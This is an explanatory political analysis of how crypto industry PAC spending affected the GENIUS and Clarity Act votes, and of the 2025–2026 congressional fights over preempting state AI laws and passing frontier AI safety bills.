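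Brown's power as a gatekeeper is a better explanation. But defeating him would make the committee friendlier to the industry only if Republicans also won the Senate. If Democrats had kept it, Warren might have become chair, as CoinGape's *Fairshake Leads Crypto PACs in 800K Daily Push Against Anti-Crypto Sherrod Brown* pointed out, and that would have been worse for the industry. The New Republic's *The Crypto Bros Are Taking Over Politics* argued that a Republican win in Ohio would almost certainly give the party the Senate. Republicans did take the Senate, and Tim Scott of South Carolina, who supported the industry's bills, became chair.

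Fairshake probably also wanted to make an example of Brown. It had spent against Porter, who chaired no committee, in a primary that could not change which party controlled the Senate. After Brown lost, Fairshake said that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

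Armstrong's claim was doubtful even then. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by 11, so he might well have lost without Fairshake's money. In 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although crypto groups spent $64 million to stop him, nearly five times what they spent on any other race. National politics had turned toward Democrats by then, so comparing the two races does not isolate the effect of the money, but it suggests that the money mattered less than the political climate.

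The 2026 race also shows that the industry cared about more than Brown's chairmanship, which he no longer held. Control of the Senate was at stake again, and a comeback by the industry's best-known target would make its threats less frightening.

### The GENIUS Act

Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies whose value is tied to another asset, usually the US dollar. The GENIUS Act was the first federal law to regulate them. It requires companies that issue stablecoins to back each coin with dollars, insured bank deposits, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets.

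The bill cleared the Banking Committee in March 2025 with the support of five Democrats. Mark Warner of Virginia said he would have voted no without the amendments the committee had just accepted, according to a fact sheet from the Senate Republican Leader. In early May, nine Democrats, including four of those five, announced they would not vote for cloture on the text as it then stood.

| Date | Bill and vote | Yes | No |
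| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 13, 2025 | GENIUS Act, Banking Committee | 18 | 6 |
| May 8, 2025 | GENIUS Act, cloture on taking up the bill | 48 | 49 |
| May 19, 2025 | GENIUS Act, second vote on the same question | 66 | 32 |
| June 17, 2025 | GENIUS Act, passage | 68 | 30 |
| May 14, 2026 | Clarity Act, Banking Committee | 15 | 9 |
| September 15, 2026 | Clarity Act, cloture | 50 | 49 |

On May 8 no Democrat voted for cloture. Republicans Josh Hawley and Rand Paul also voted no, and Majority Leader John Thune switched his vote to no at the end so that he could call the vote again (American Banker's *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out*). Republicans had 53 seats, so with Hawley and Paul opposed, the bill needed nine Democratic votes.

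White's *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate* lists Warner, Ruben Gallego of Arizona, Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland, Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware and Andy Kim of New Jersey among the Democrats who had been friendly to crypto but voted no. Some had been early cosponsors of the bill.

The nine Democrats, led by Gallego, said the bill did too little to stop money laundering and other misuse of stablecoins, and that it could endanger the financial system, DL News reported. After the vote, Gallego said the text was unfinished and Republicans had refused to allow more time (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego's *Gallego Statement on GENIUS Act Cloture Vote*). Thune replied on the floor that Democrats could have changed the bill during debate if they had voted for cloture (Congressional Record). The Democrats could also have filibustered the bill itself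 later, so a yes vote would have left them some leverage, but it would have let debate start on a text they had not agreed to.

Democrats also objected to President Trump's crypto business. His family's company, World Liberty Financial, had issued a stablecoin, and an investment firm owned by the Emirati government was using it in a $2 billion deal with the crypto exchange Binance. The nine Democrats did not mention Trump in their statement, but several Democrats wanted the bill to stop him and other officials from profiting from crypto while in office.

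Over the next 11 days, negotiators added limits on stablecoins issued by large technology companies and strengthened customers' claims against bankrupt issuers. The changes did not stop Trump's family from profiting from its stablecoin. Sixteen Democrats voted for cloture on May 19, including Gallego, Warner, Gillibrand, Alsobrooks and Blunt Rochester. The Senate passed the bill in June, the House accepted it in July, and Trump signed it.

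Crypto super PACs spent $10 million supporting Gallego in 2024 and about as much supporting Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. Both were among the Democrats who opposed cloture on May 8 and supported it on May 19. Like Scott Brown in the 2010 banking fight, Gallego withheld a vote that the sponsors needed and supported the bill once it changed. The industry's money did not prevent him from leading the group that blocked its bill, though it may have made him more willing to make a deal.

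### The larger bill that stalled

The industry's main goal was a broader law on how crypto markets work. The Clarity Act, which runs to more than 600 pages, would divide oversight of crypto between the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). The CFTC is far smaller but would get most of the authority. Critics said the industry wanted a weaker regulator, but industry executives denied this.

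The House passed a version of the CLARITY Act in 2025. In May 2026 the Senate Banking Committee approved the bill with votes from Gallego and Alsobrooks, but both later withdrew their support. By July the bill had no committed Democratic votes, according to Forkast's *The CLARITY Act’s Floor Vote Week Is Here* (2026).

The main dispute was about Trump's crypto interests, which the GENIUS Act had not restricted. Gallego and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, sent the White House a compromise. It would have required Trump to sell his crypto businesses and allowed state attorneys general to enforce a ban on officials and their spouses issuing or sponsoring digital assets. Trump had not agreed to it by August (LexBlog's *Senate Adjourns Without Clarity Act Vote* (2026)). Hawley objected separately that customers might move their money from bank accounts into crypto.

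The cloture vote on September 15 fell ten votes short. Democrats said the ethics rules were too weak, according to Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns*. Gillibrand had been urging other Democrats to support the bill until hours before the vote, then voted no (Sledge 2026, *Crypto Darling Gillibrand’s 11th-Hour Flip-Flop Helps Block Trump Crypto Bill*).

The bill will die on January 3, 2027, unless the Senate passes it before then. *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) reported that passage looked unlikely in mid-November. House Democrats, who will hold the majority from January, were discussing their own broader bill, which would build on investor protections that Representative Maxine Waters had proposed.

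### Did fear of Fairshake move votes?

White thinks that much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress came from fear, and the timing of events makes this plausible. Brown lost his seat in November 2024, Fairshake announced new campaign funds within weeks, and 18 Democrats voted for the industry's bill the following June. Senators rarely admit to voting out of fear, so the evidence has to come from how and when they voted.

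Fear of Fairshake cannot easily explain why 16 Democrats supported cloture on May 19 after none had on May 8, because Fairshake was just as rich on both dates. The bill, however, had changed in ways that addressed some of the nine Democrats' objections. Fear could still have made them keener to reach a deal, or willing to accept smaller changes than they would otherwise have demanded. Their failure to get limits on Trump's profits is consistent with that.

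The election calendar also counts against fear of Fairshake as the main explanation. Of the six crypto-friendly Democrats whom White named, only Warner faced voters in 2026. The other five had just won terms that ran until the 2030 election. Fairshake could oppose them then, but a senator has much less reason to worry about an attack that far away.

Many of these Democrats had supported some kind of crypto law before Fairshake showed its power in elections. Gillibrand had been working on crypto legislation with the Wyoming Republican Cynthia Lummis since 2022, the year before Fairshake was founded. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, wanted to attach a stablecoin bill to an aviation law in April 2024, after Porter's defeat but several months before Fairshake began its campaign against Brown. But Schumer voted against the GENIUS Act a year later, so a senator's support for a stablecoin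 law in general didn't guarantee a vote for a particular bill.

Constituents may have mattered too. Coinbase estimated that 52 million Americans owned cryptocurrency in 2023. Senators could reasonably think that many of their voters wanted clearer rules, even though Coinbase benefits from a high estimate and owners don't necessarily vote on the issue.

Stablecoins were also growing quickly without a federal law. Thune's office said monthly transactions had risen from $521 billion to $710 billion in a year. A Democrat who distrusted the industry could therefore prefer modest rules to none. Brady and Volden found the same kind of drift with the minimum wage.

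The Clarity Act is the best test of the fear explanation. The vote came seven weeks before an election, when crypto groups had roughly $260 million in campaign funds and Brown had not yet made his comeback. Democrats had more reason to be afraid than in May 2025, but they all voted no. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) likewise concludes that record spending did not win the industry enough Senate support.

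This doesn't prove Fairshake had no influence in 2025. The Clarity Act was a much bigger bill, and with an election so near, Democrats had more reason to deny Trump a victory. Democrats also did well across the country in November. If senators saw that coming, they may have worried less about Fairshake, since attack ads matter most in close races.

The industry was also giving Democrats less reason to cooperate. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that over the 2026 campaign, Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats, including in primaries. Democrats who saw these figures might have doubted that voting for the Clarity Act would give them much protection against such spending.

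Legislators' prior views and the changes to the bill therefore explain the GENIUS Act votes better than fear of the industry's election spending does. The industry's money probably made some Democrats more eager to find a version they could support, but it could not make them accept one that did not address their main objection.

Fairshake's threats are likely to be less effective in the next Congress. Its candidates won all 74 races in 2026 where they were favorites, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones, by White's count. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losing candidates. Crypto groups still have roughly $90 million left, which is enough to frighten a member in a close primary. The industry did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million it spent backed winners.

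## The 2025 attempts to suspend state AI laws

Much of the AI industry, like the cryptocurrency industry, needed Congress to pass legislation. By the middle of 2025, nearly 100 state AI laws were in force and nearly 1,000 more were on the way, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Microsoft, Meta and other large companies wanted Congress to suspend these laws, so their opponents had the easier task of blocking legislation. A moratorium passed the House that spring and seemed to have enough votes in the Senate, but the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 to 1. A second attempt in the autumn never came to a vote.

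### A ten-year ban inside a tax bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put it in their party's budget bill. Democrats tried to remove it, but the committee approved it by 29 to 24, as Bracy reports in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* notes that the moratorium would have covered laws on the use of AI in hiring, housing and government benefits.

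The House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214 on May 22 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). The vote is very weak evidence of what members thought of the moratorium, because the bill was 940 pages long and dealt mainly with taxes, spending and immigration. Opposition picked up only after the vote, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. On June 3 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted that she hadn't known the provision was there and said she would have voted no if she had. By that account her vote was pivotal, since a no from her would have defeated the bill 214 to 215. Republican leaders might, however, have found another vote or dropped the provision.

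### What it cost to avoid the filibuster

As an ordinary bill, the moratorium would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation required only a simple majority, but the Byrd rule limits it to budget measures. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on federal money. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, ruled that this version satisfied the Byrd rule. Inside Global Tech's *Senate parliamentarian clears revised state AI enforcement moratorium for reconciliation bill* (2025) called her ruling a surprise.

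The change weakened the moratorium. Divided equally, $500 million comes to $10 million a state, which California or New York could easily have turned down to keep its laws.

It also created new opponents, because a Republican from a rural state could now object to the moratorium over broadband money without caring about AI. Advocacy groups warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of an existing $42 billion broadband program as well as the new money, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). They had some grounds for this. Under the last version Cruz offered, printed in the Congressional Record, a state that accepted the new money and then broke the pause could lose "grant funds", and the wording did not clearly limit these to the new funds.

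Under reconciliation, opponents could not block the moratorium with the 41 votes that sustain a filibuster. It was already in the text, so they needed a majority to remove it, and a tie would leave it in place. That same night, an amendment to remove a tax credit for private school scholarships failed 50 to 50. Even with the votes of all 47 Democrats and independents, opponents of the moratorium needed four Republicans.

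### The deal that lasted a day

Two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, had said they opposed the moratorium, but the party's loudest critic of it was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on AI imitations of musicians. On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws in both areas. Blackburn also hoped the deal would lead Cruz to advance the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Politico reporting cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

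That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis arguing that the exemptions might not work. The compromise spared a child safety law only if it was "generally applicable" and dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A law written specifically for AI chatbots might fail the first condition, and a company could use the second to challenge almost any law that was expensive to follow. A letter from 130 organizations made a similar point. Cruz would not remove the wording about burdens, and Blackburn left the deal, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

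Conservative activists also pressured Blackburn. Nguyen writes in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that the lawyer Mike Davis and the podcaster Steve Bannon spent Monday urging listeners to call their senators. Davis said 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also called Blackburn to offer his support if she backed out, though her office disputes that he persuaded her to do so.

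In a statement quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), Blackburn said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and online privacy rules. The legal objection fits her behavior best, since she had already accepted a moratorium that she thought protected children and artists. But the analysis and the phone calls arrived within hours of each other, so nobody can really separate their effects.

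### Who was decisive before the 99–1 vote

Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the whole provision. Nguyen's account allows a rough count of the declared votes, assuming that every Democrat and independent supported removal.

| Situation | Votes to remove the moratorium | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackburn keeps the deal | 49 | Moratorium stays |
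| Blackburn leaves the deal | 50 | Moratorium stays on a tie |
| Susan Collins joins Blackburn | 51 | Moratorium goes |
| Recorded vote on July 1 | 99 | Moratorium goes |

Once Collins had joined, any of the four Republicans could have saved the moratorium by switching sides. Blackburn has the strongest claim to have been decisive, because both sides were bargaining over her vote. If Blackburn had kept the deal, the vote would have tied and the moratorium would have survived, even if Collins had always intended to vote for removal.

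By then the remaining Republicans had little reason to defend a provision that was going to lose. Cruz withdrew the compromise, told the Senate that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote", and suggested removing the moratorium by voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call. It began at 4:09 a.m. on July 1, according to the Senate Press Gallery (2025), and Cruz voted to remove his own provision. The only senator to vote no was Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced that he would not seek reelection.

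Cruz said that President Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Its supporters hoped that Trump would endorse it publicly during the night, which might have given Republicans a reason to hold out, but he did not. Davis was asking the White House to stay out of it.

The vote therefore shows that almost no senator wanted to go on record for a measure that was bound to fail, not that 99 senators opposed the moratorium. Opposition to the 2009 tobacco bill similarly shrank once cloture had settled the result. Close to half the Senate may well have supported the five-year version. Cruz said the deal would have passed easily, and lobbyists who favored it thought on Monday morning that they had the votes.

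A left-right ranking of senators would have been a poor way to predict which ones were pivotal. It might have identified Collins, a moderate, but not the conservatives Hawley, Paul and Blackburn, who joined Democrats because they distrusted large technology companies or wanted to protect state laws.

Republican leaders also had to protect the rest of the bill. The Senate passed it 51 to 50 with the vice president's vote, according to the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025), and the House accepted the Senate's text 218 to 214. Greene had promised to vote against any version that contained the moratorium. She and one other Republican could have tied the House vote and defeated the party's main tax bill. Must-pass bills can carry unpopular provisions, but adding one is risky when there are no votes to spare.

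The industry was also divided. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that Anthropic lobbied against it and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticized it in The New York Times. Lobbying reports don't show how much either side spent on the moratorium alone. The best-documented pressure on Republican senators came from their own party's state officials. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, as did about 40 state attorneys general from both parties.

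The moratorium's defeat is only weak evidence that Congress would protect state laws on frontier AI safety. Transformer argued that a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks would probably have passed, because many opponents cared mostly about children and other immediate harms. That is a guess, but Blackburn's willingness to make a deal supports it.

### The defense bill

Supporters of preemption tried again in November, this time by seeking to attach it to the annual defense authorization, a must-pass bill. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the effort, which was aimed partly at emerging rules in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Trump now supported them openly, demanding "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State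 Regulatory Regimes" in a post quoted in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025).

On December 2, Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision and that supporters were looking for another place to put it (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). The final bill left the provision out, which MeriTalk attributes to strong resistance from both parties.

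Preemption failed in December despite Trump's open support, although his silence had seemed important in July. One likely reason is that the defense bill, unlike the budget bill, could be filibustered. Supporters needed at least seven votes from outside their party, or enough senators willing to accept preemption to get a defense bill.

The attempt ended in private negotiations, so no vote can identify a pivotal senator. Scalise was one of the provision's main sponsors, so party leaders don't seem to have blocked it out of dislike. The negotiators from the two Armed Services Committees may have wanted to keep a dispute about AI out of their bill, or the leaders may have counted votes and found too few, and the result would have been the same in either case.

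### The executive order

On December 11, about a week after Scalise gave up on using the defense bill, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) quotes its goal as "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". The order told officials to identify state laws that require ideological bias or make AI models alter truthful answers. It also restricted some federal funding, including broadband grants, for states that did not follow its policy, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Five months earlier, 99 senators had voted to remove a provision that used broadband money in much the same way.

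The order still left the main job, setting a single national standard, to Congress. According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*, it called for the administration to work with members on a standard that would override conflicting state laws and protect children and copyright.

An order to federal agencies does not repeal a state law. Congress can authorize an agency to override state law, but it has not passed a broad AI law that does so. Because Congress has that power, the privacy group EPIC's claim that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, reported in Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), is too strong as a general rule. States do not seem to have been deterred. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June 2026 that they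 were increasingly regulating AI.

The order could still affect votes in Congress. If a senator expects the loss of federal money to make states weaken their laws, he or she has less reason to accept a federal bill that replaces those laws.

### The arguments over preemption

Supporters of preemption say that AI products cross state lines, so 50 sets of rules would burden developers, especially startups that cannot afford to follow them all. The largest states could also end up setting policy for everyone, because a company that trains one model for the whole country may have to satisfy the strictest state's law, which people elsewhere had no vote on. Supporters add that the resulting delay and expense would help China. After the Senate vote, Doug Kelly of the Meta-backed American Edge Project warned that a "patchwork of red tape" would bury American innovation.

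Opponents reply that the 2025 moratorium offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* calls preemption without a replacement unprecedented. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had failed to pass online privacy or AI bills, while states had passed laws to protect children and performers. A pause would have removed those protections in exchange for a promise that Congress might act later. Greene argued that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years, so it is dangerous to restrict states for that long. Eric Lucero, a Republican state lawmaker in Minnesota, said that many industries already deal with different state and local rules, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

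Both sides have a good point, but about different laws. Rules on how companies build and test their most capable models are the best candidates for a national standard, because it makes little sense to test the same model in 50 ways. The argument about China is also strongest for these rules. It is much weaker for a state law on the software landlords use to screen tenants, because such a law is unlikely to slow the leading developers. The 2025 moratorium covered both kinds of law, so it united opponents who had little else in common. Even for the most capable models, the moratorium would have meant having no rule until Congress passed one, and the case for a national standard does not justify that gap.

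### What blocking is worth when states can act

If Congress does nothing, state laws stay in force. A company that blocks a federal AI bill may therefore still be regulated, which changes how much it should be willing to spend on blocking the bill.

Suppose a developer would pay $60 million a year to follow a federal safety law and $100 million to follow the various state laws. Following both would cost $130 million, because some of the work overlaps.

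| What Congress does | Yearly cost if states have no AI laws | Yearly cost if state laws are in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes nothing | $0 | $100 million |
| Passes federal duties and keeps state laws | $60 million | $130 million |
| Passes federal duties and overrides state laws | $60 million | $60 million |

Without state laws, blocking either version of the federal bill saves the company $60 million a year. With state laws, blocking a bill that keeps them saves $30 million, and blocking a bill that overrides them costs $40 million. The company should want the bill that overrides state laws to pass, even though it contains safety duties.

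If all 100 senators are indifferent and the company will spend no more than one year's savings, Groseclose and Snyder's arithmetic puts the cost of passing the bill that keeps state laws, for supporters who move first, at about $146 million when states have no AI laws and about $73 million when they do. State laws can therefore make a federal law easier to pass without changing any senator's views.

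This also explains why a moratorium would have been so valuable to the companies. In the example, it would have saved the developer $100 million a year and raised the value of blocking later federal bills back to $60 million. The companies would have had much less reason to accept national rules, even though supporters described the pause as time for Congress to write them.

This works only if state laws are costly for companies. If a company expects courts to strike those laws down, or thinks it can persuade states not to pass them, it again has a reason to block a federal law in Congress. Companies also lobby the states. During the moratorium fight, a software trade group urged New York lawmakers to withdraw the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill.

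Outside reconciliation, senators who want to keep state AI laws can filibuster preemption, and those who oppose federal safety duties can filibuster them, so the obvious compromise is a bill that includes some preemption and some safety duties. By June 2026, a bipartisan House draft proposed preempting state laws for three years as part of a federal framework, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

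## The AI safety bills that stalled in Congress in 2026

In 2026, members of both chambers tried to trade federal safety duties for preemption of state laws. None of their bills got a floor vote before the election on November 3. The main House bill stayed in committee, and the senators negotiating the main Senate bill could not agree on a text. With no roll calls to show who blocked these bills, the best evidence is members' stated objections and what party leaders chose to schedule.

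### The FRONTIER Act

In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered frontier models, cybersecurity and the workforce, and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026)). On the day of its release, a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) opposed its preemption of state laws (Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026)). Some industry groups also opposed the draft (the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)).

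In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors, two from each party. It applied to companies that had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them would have to publish a report on each new model. Those that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also need a risk plan and a yearly independent audit. Those that had spent at least $10 billion would have to hire an outside organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The two spending tiers also had minimum revenues.

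The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, though the secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Companies could challenge an order in court. They would also gain some protection because no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

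The preemption clause was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause targeted laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which regulate how developers handle catastrophic risks. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

ARI welcomed some of the changes but still objected to preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that many Democrats considered the bill a nonstarter because of preemption, and that party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them. But at least one safety advocate, a policy manager at Secure AI Now, credited the sponsors with listening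 to a wide range of groups (statement published by Capitol Releases).

House Republicans had enough seats to pass the bill without Democratic support, but their leaders had not adopted it. In June, Majority Leader Steve Scalise said he would look to Brett Guthrie, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, for AI legislation, rather than to Obernolte. Guthrie was friendlier, calling the June draft a possible starting point and telling reporters not to "count out" a law that year (Whitford (2026), in *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). He partly endorsed the FRONTIER Act in October, but the bill had still been before his committee when the House left for its election recess in September.

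Less controversial AI bills fared no better on the floor. In June the House Science Committee considered ten of them and approved at least two by 29 to 0, according to the House Science Committee Republicans. One told a federal agency to write voluntary guidelines for preparing government data for use in AI. By Saxena's count, the AI bills that cleared committee that summer were all still waiting in mid-September. A bill with unanimous committee support is normally a good candidate for suspension of the rules, so disagreement over safety cannot explain the whole delay. House leaders probably gave AI legislation a low priority.

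### The Senate talks

In 2026, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar worked with Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, on a new version of an AI bill they had gotten through committee in the previous Congress. Cruz scheduled an AI markup before the August recess but canceled it to concentrate on child safety.

In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Gold (2026) reported on September 10, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

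Nobody published the bill's text, but Reuters learned the main terms from people close to the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes them. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should test the models.

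On September 23, Thune described a milder bill to Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*. It would require companies to report serious risks and plan for them, but testing before release would be voluntary. Kight mentions no power to block a model. The two reports may describe different versions, or the negotiators may have weakened the bill in between. The difference matters because the government would struggle to justify blocking a model if the developer could refuse testing.

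Thune named two main disputes with Democrats. Democrats wanted mandatory testing, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted the Commerce Department to be able to write AI rules, which Thune feared would give the executive branch too much control. Cantwell was not part of the negotiations but had given feedback in the past. She opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

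On September 16, ARI and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, made similar demands in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked for binding standards and a federal floor, as well as mandatory, independent audits. The Senate draft would have overridden state laws, and Thune's version also left testing optional, so some of the groups that most wanted an AI safety law had good reason to oppose the draft.

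The bill needed at least seven votes from outside the Republican Party. Klobuchar was trying to recruit Cantwell and Chris Coons of Delaware as cosponsors. Cantwell's support would probably have reassured other Democrats, though neither she nor Coons was necessarily the 60th vote.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on a bill, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. Republicans could presumably have approved the bill in committee on their own, but without Democratic votes it would have failed at cloture.

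Thune controlled the Senate floor and co-wrote the AI bill, but he and Cruz had not reached an agreement with enough Democrats. Chuck Schumer's refusal to schedule the competition bill in 2022 is therefore a poor comparison.

### The bill that was ready for a vote

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bipartisan bill, S. 2938, in 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a program to test advanced AI systems for dangers such as loss of control. On September 15, 2026, they pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that the bill would make sure it continued.

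They did not get their vote before the election. Thune may not have wanted to promote a rival to the bill he was negotiating, but that is a guess.

Other senators tried to pass bills without using much floor time. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control. He thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Around the end of September, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, although the Senate passed two of his other bills (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A failed request for unanimous consent is almost no evidence of whether a bill has 60 supporters.

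### What the companies wanted

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The company wanted a federal system for testing frontier models and argued in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a "patchwork of state laws" would not produce a coherent system.

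Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Thune in September to discuss AI safety, and they also talked about Thune's bill. Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it on October 16. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft, as reported | Anthropic's draft |
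| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testing | Mandatory for the largest developers, by organizations the government licenses | Optional in Thune's account; Democrats wanted it mandatory | Mandatory, but evaluators certify themselves |
| Stopping a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary issues an order, which the company can challenge | The government blocks release, and the company can challenge this in court | The Commerce Department must first persuade a court |
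| Federal standards | Commerce writes minimum requirements | Cantwell wanted Commerce to write rules; Thune resisted | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides them | Overrides them | Overrides them and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risks |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. This is a serious problem if developers choose their own evaluators and nobody sets minimum standards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected to the court procedure because the draft required a judge to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but did not mention the harm a dangerous model might cause if the court did not block it.

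There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, since a government that can stop a model on its own authority could use that power against a company it dislikes. Hashim attributes the draft partly to how the Trump administration treated Anthropic. But that risk doesn't justify letting the evaluators certify themselves or having the judge hear about only one kind of harm. Hashim also says the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI systems that automate AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

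Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had earlier backed Sen. Cruz's AI framework and his SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework*. Their support suggests that they preferred lighter rules, but it doesn't show what they thought of the 2026 Senate draft, which Cruz was also helping to write. Google is not on the list, and its position on the 2026 bills is unclear. The trade group TechNet called for a federal framework and described the Obernolte–Trahan draft as a "constructive starting point".

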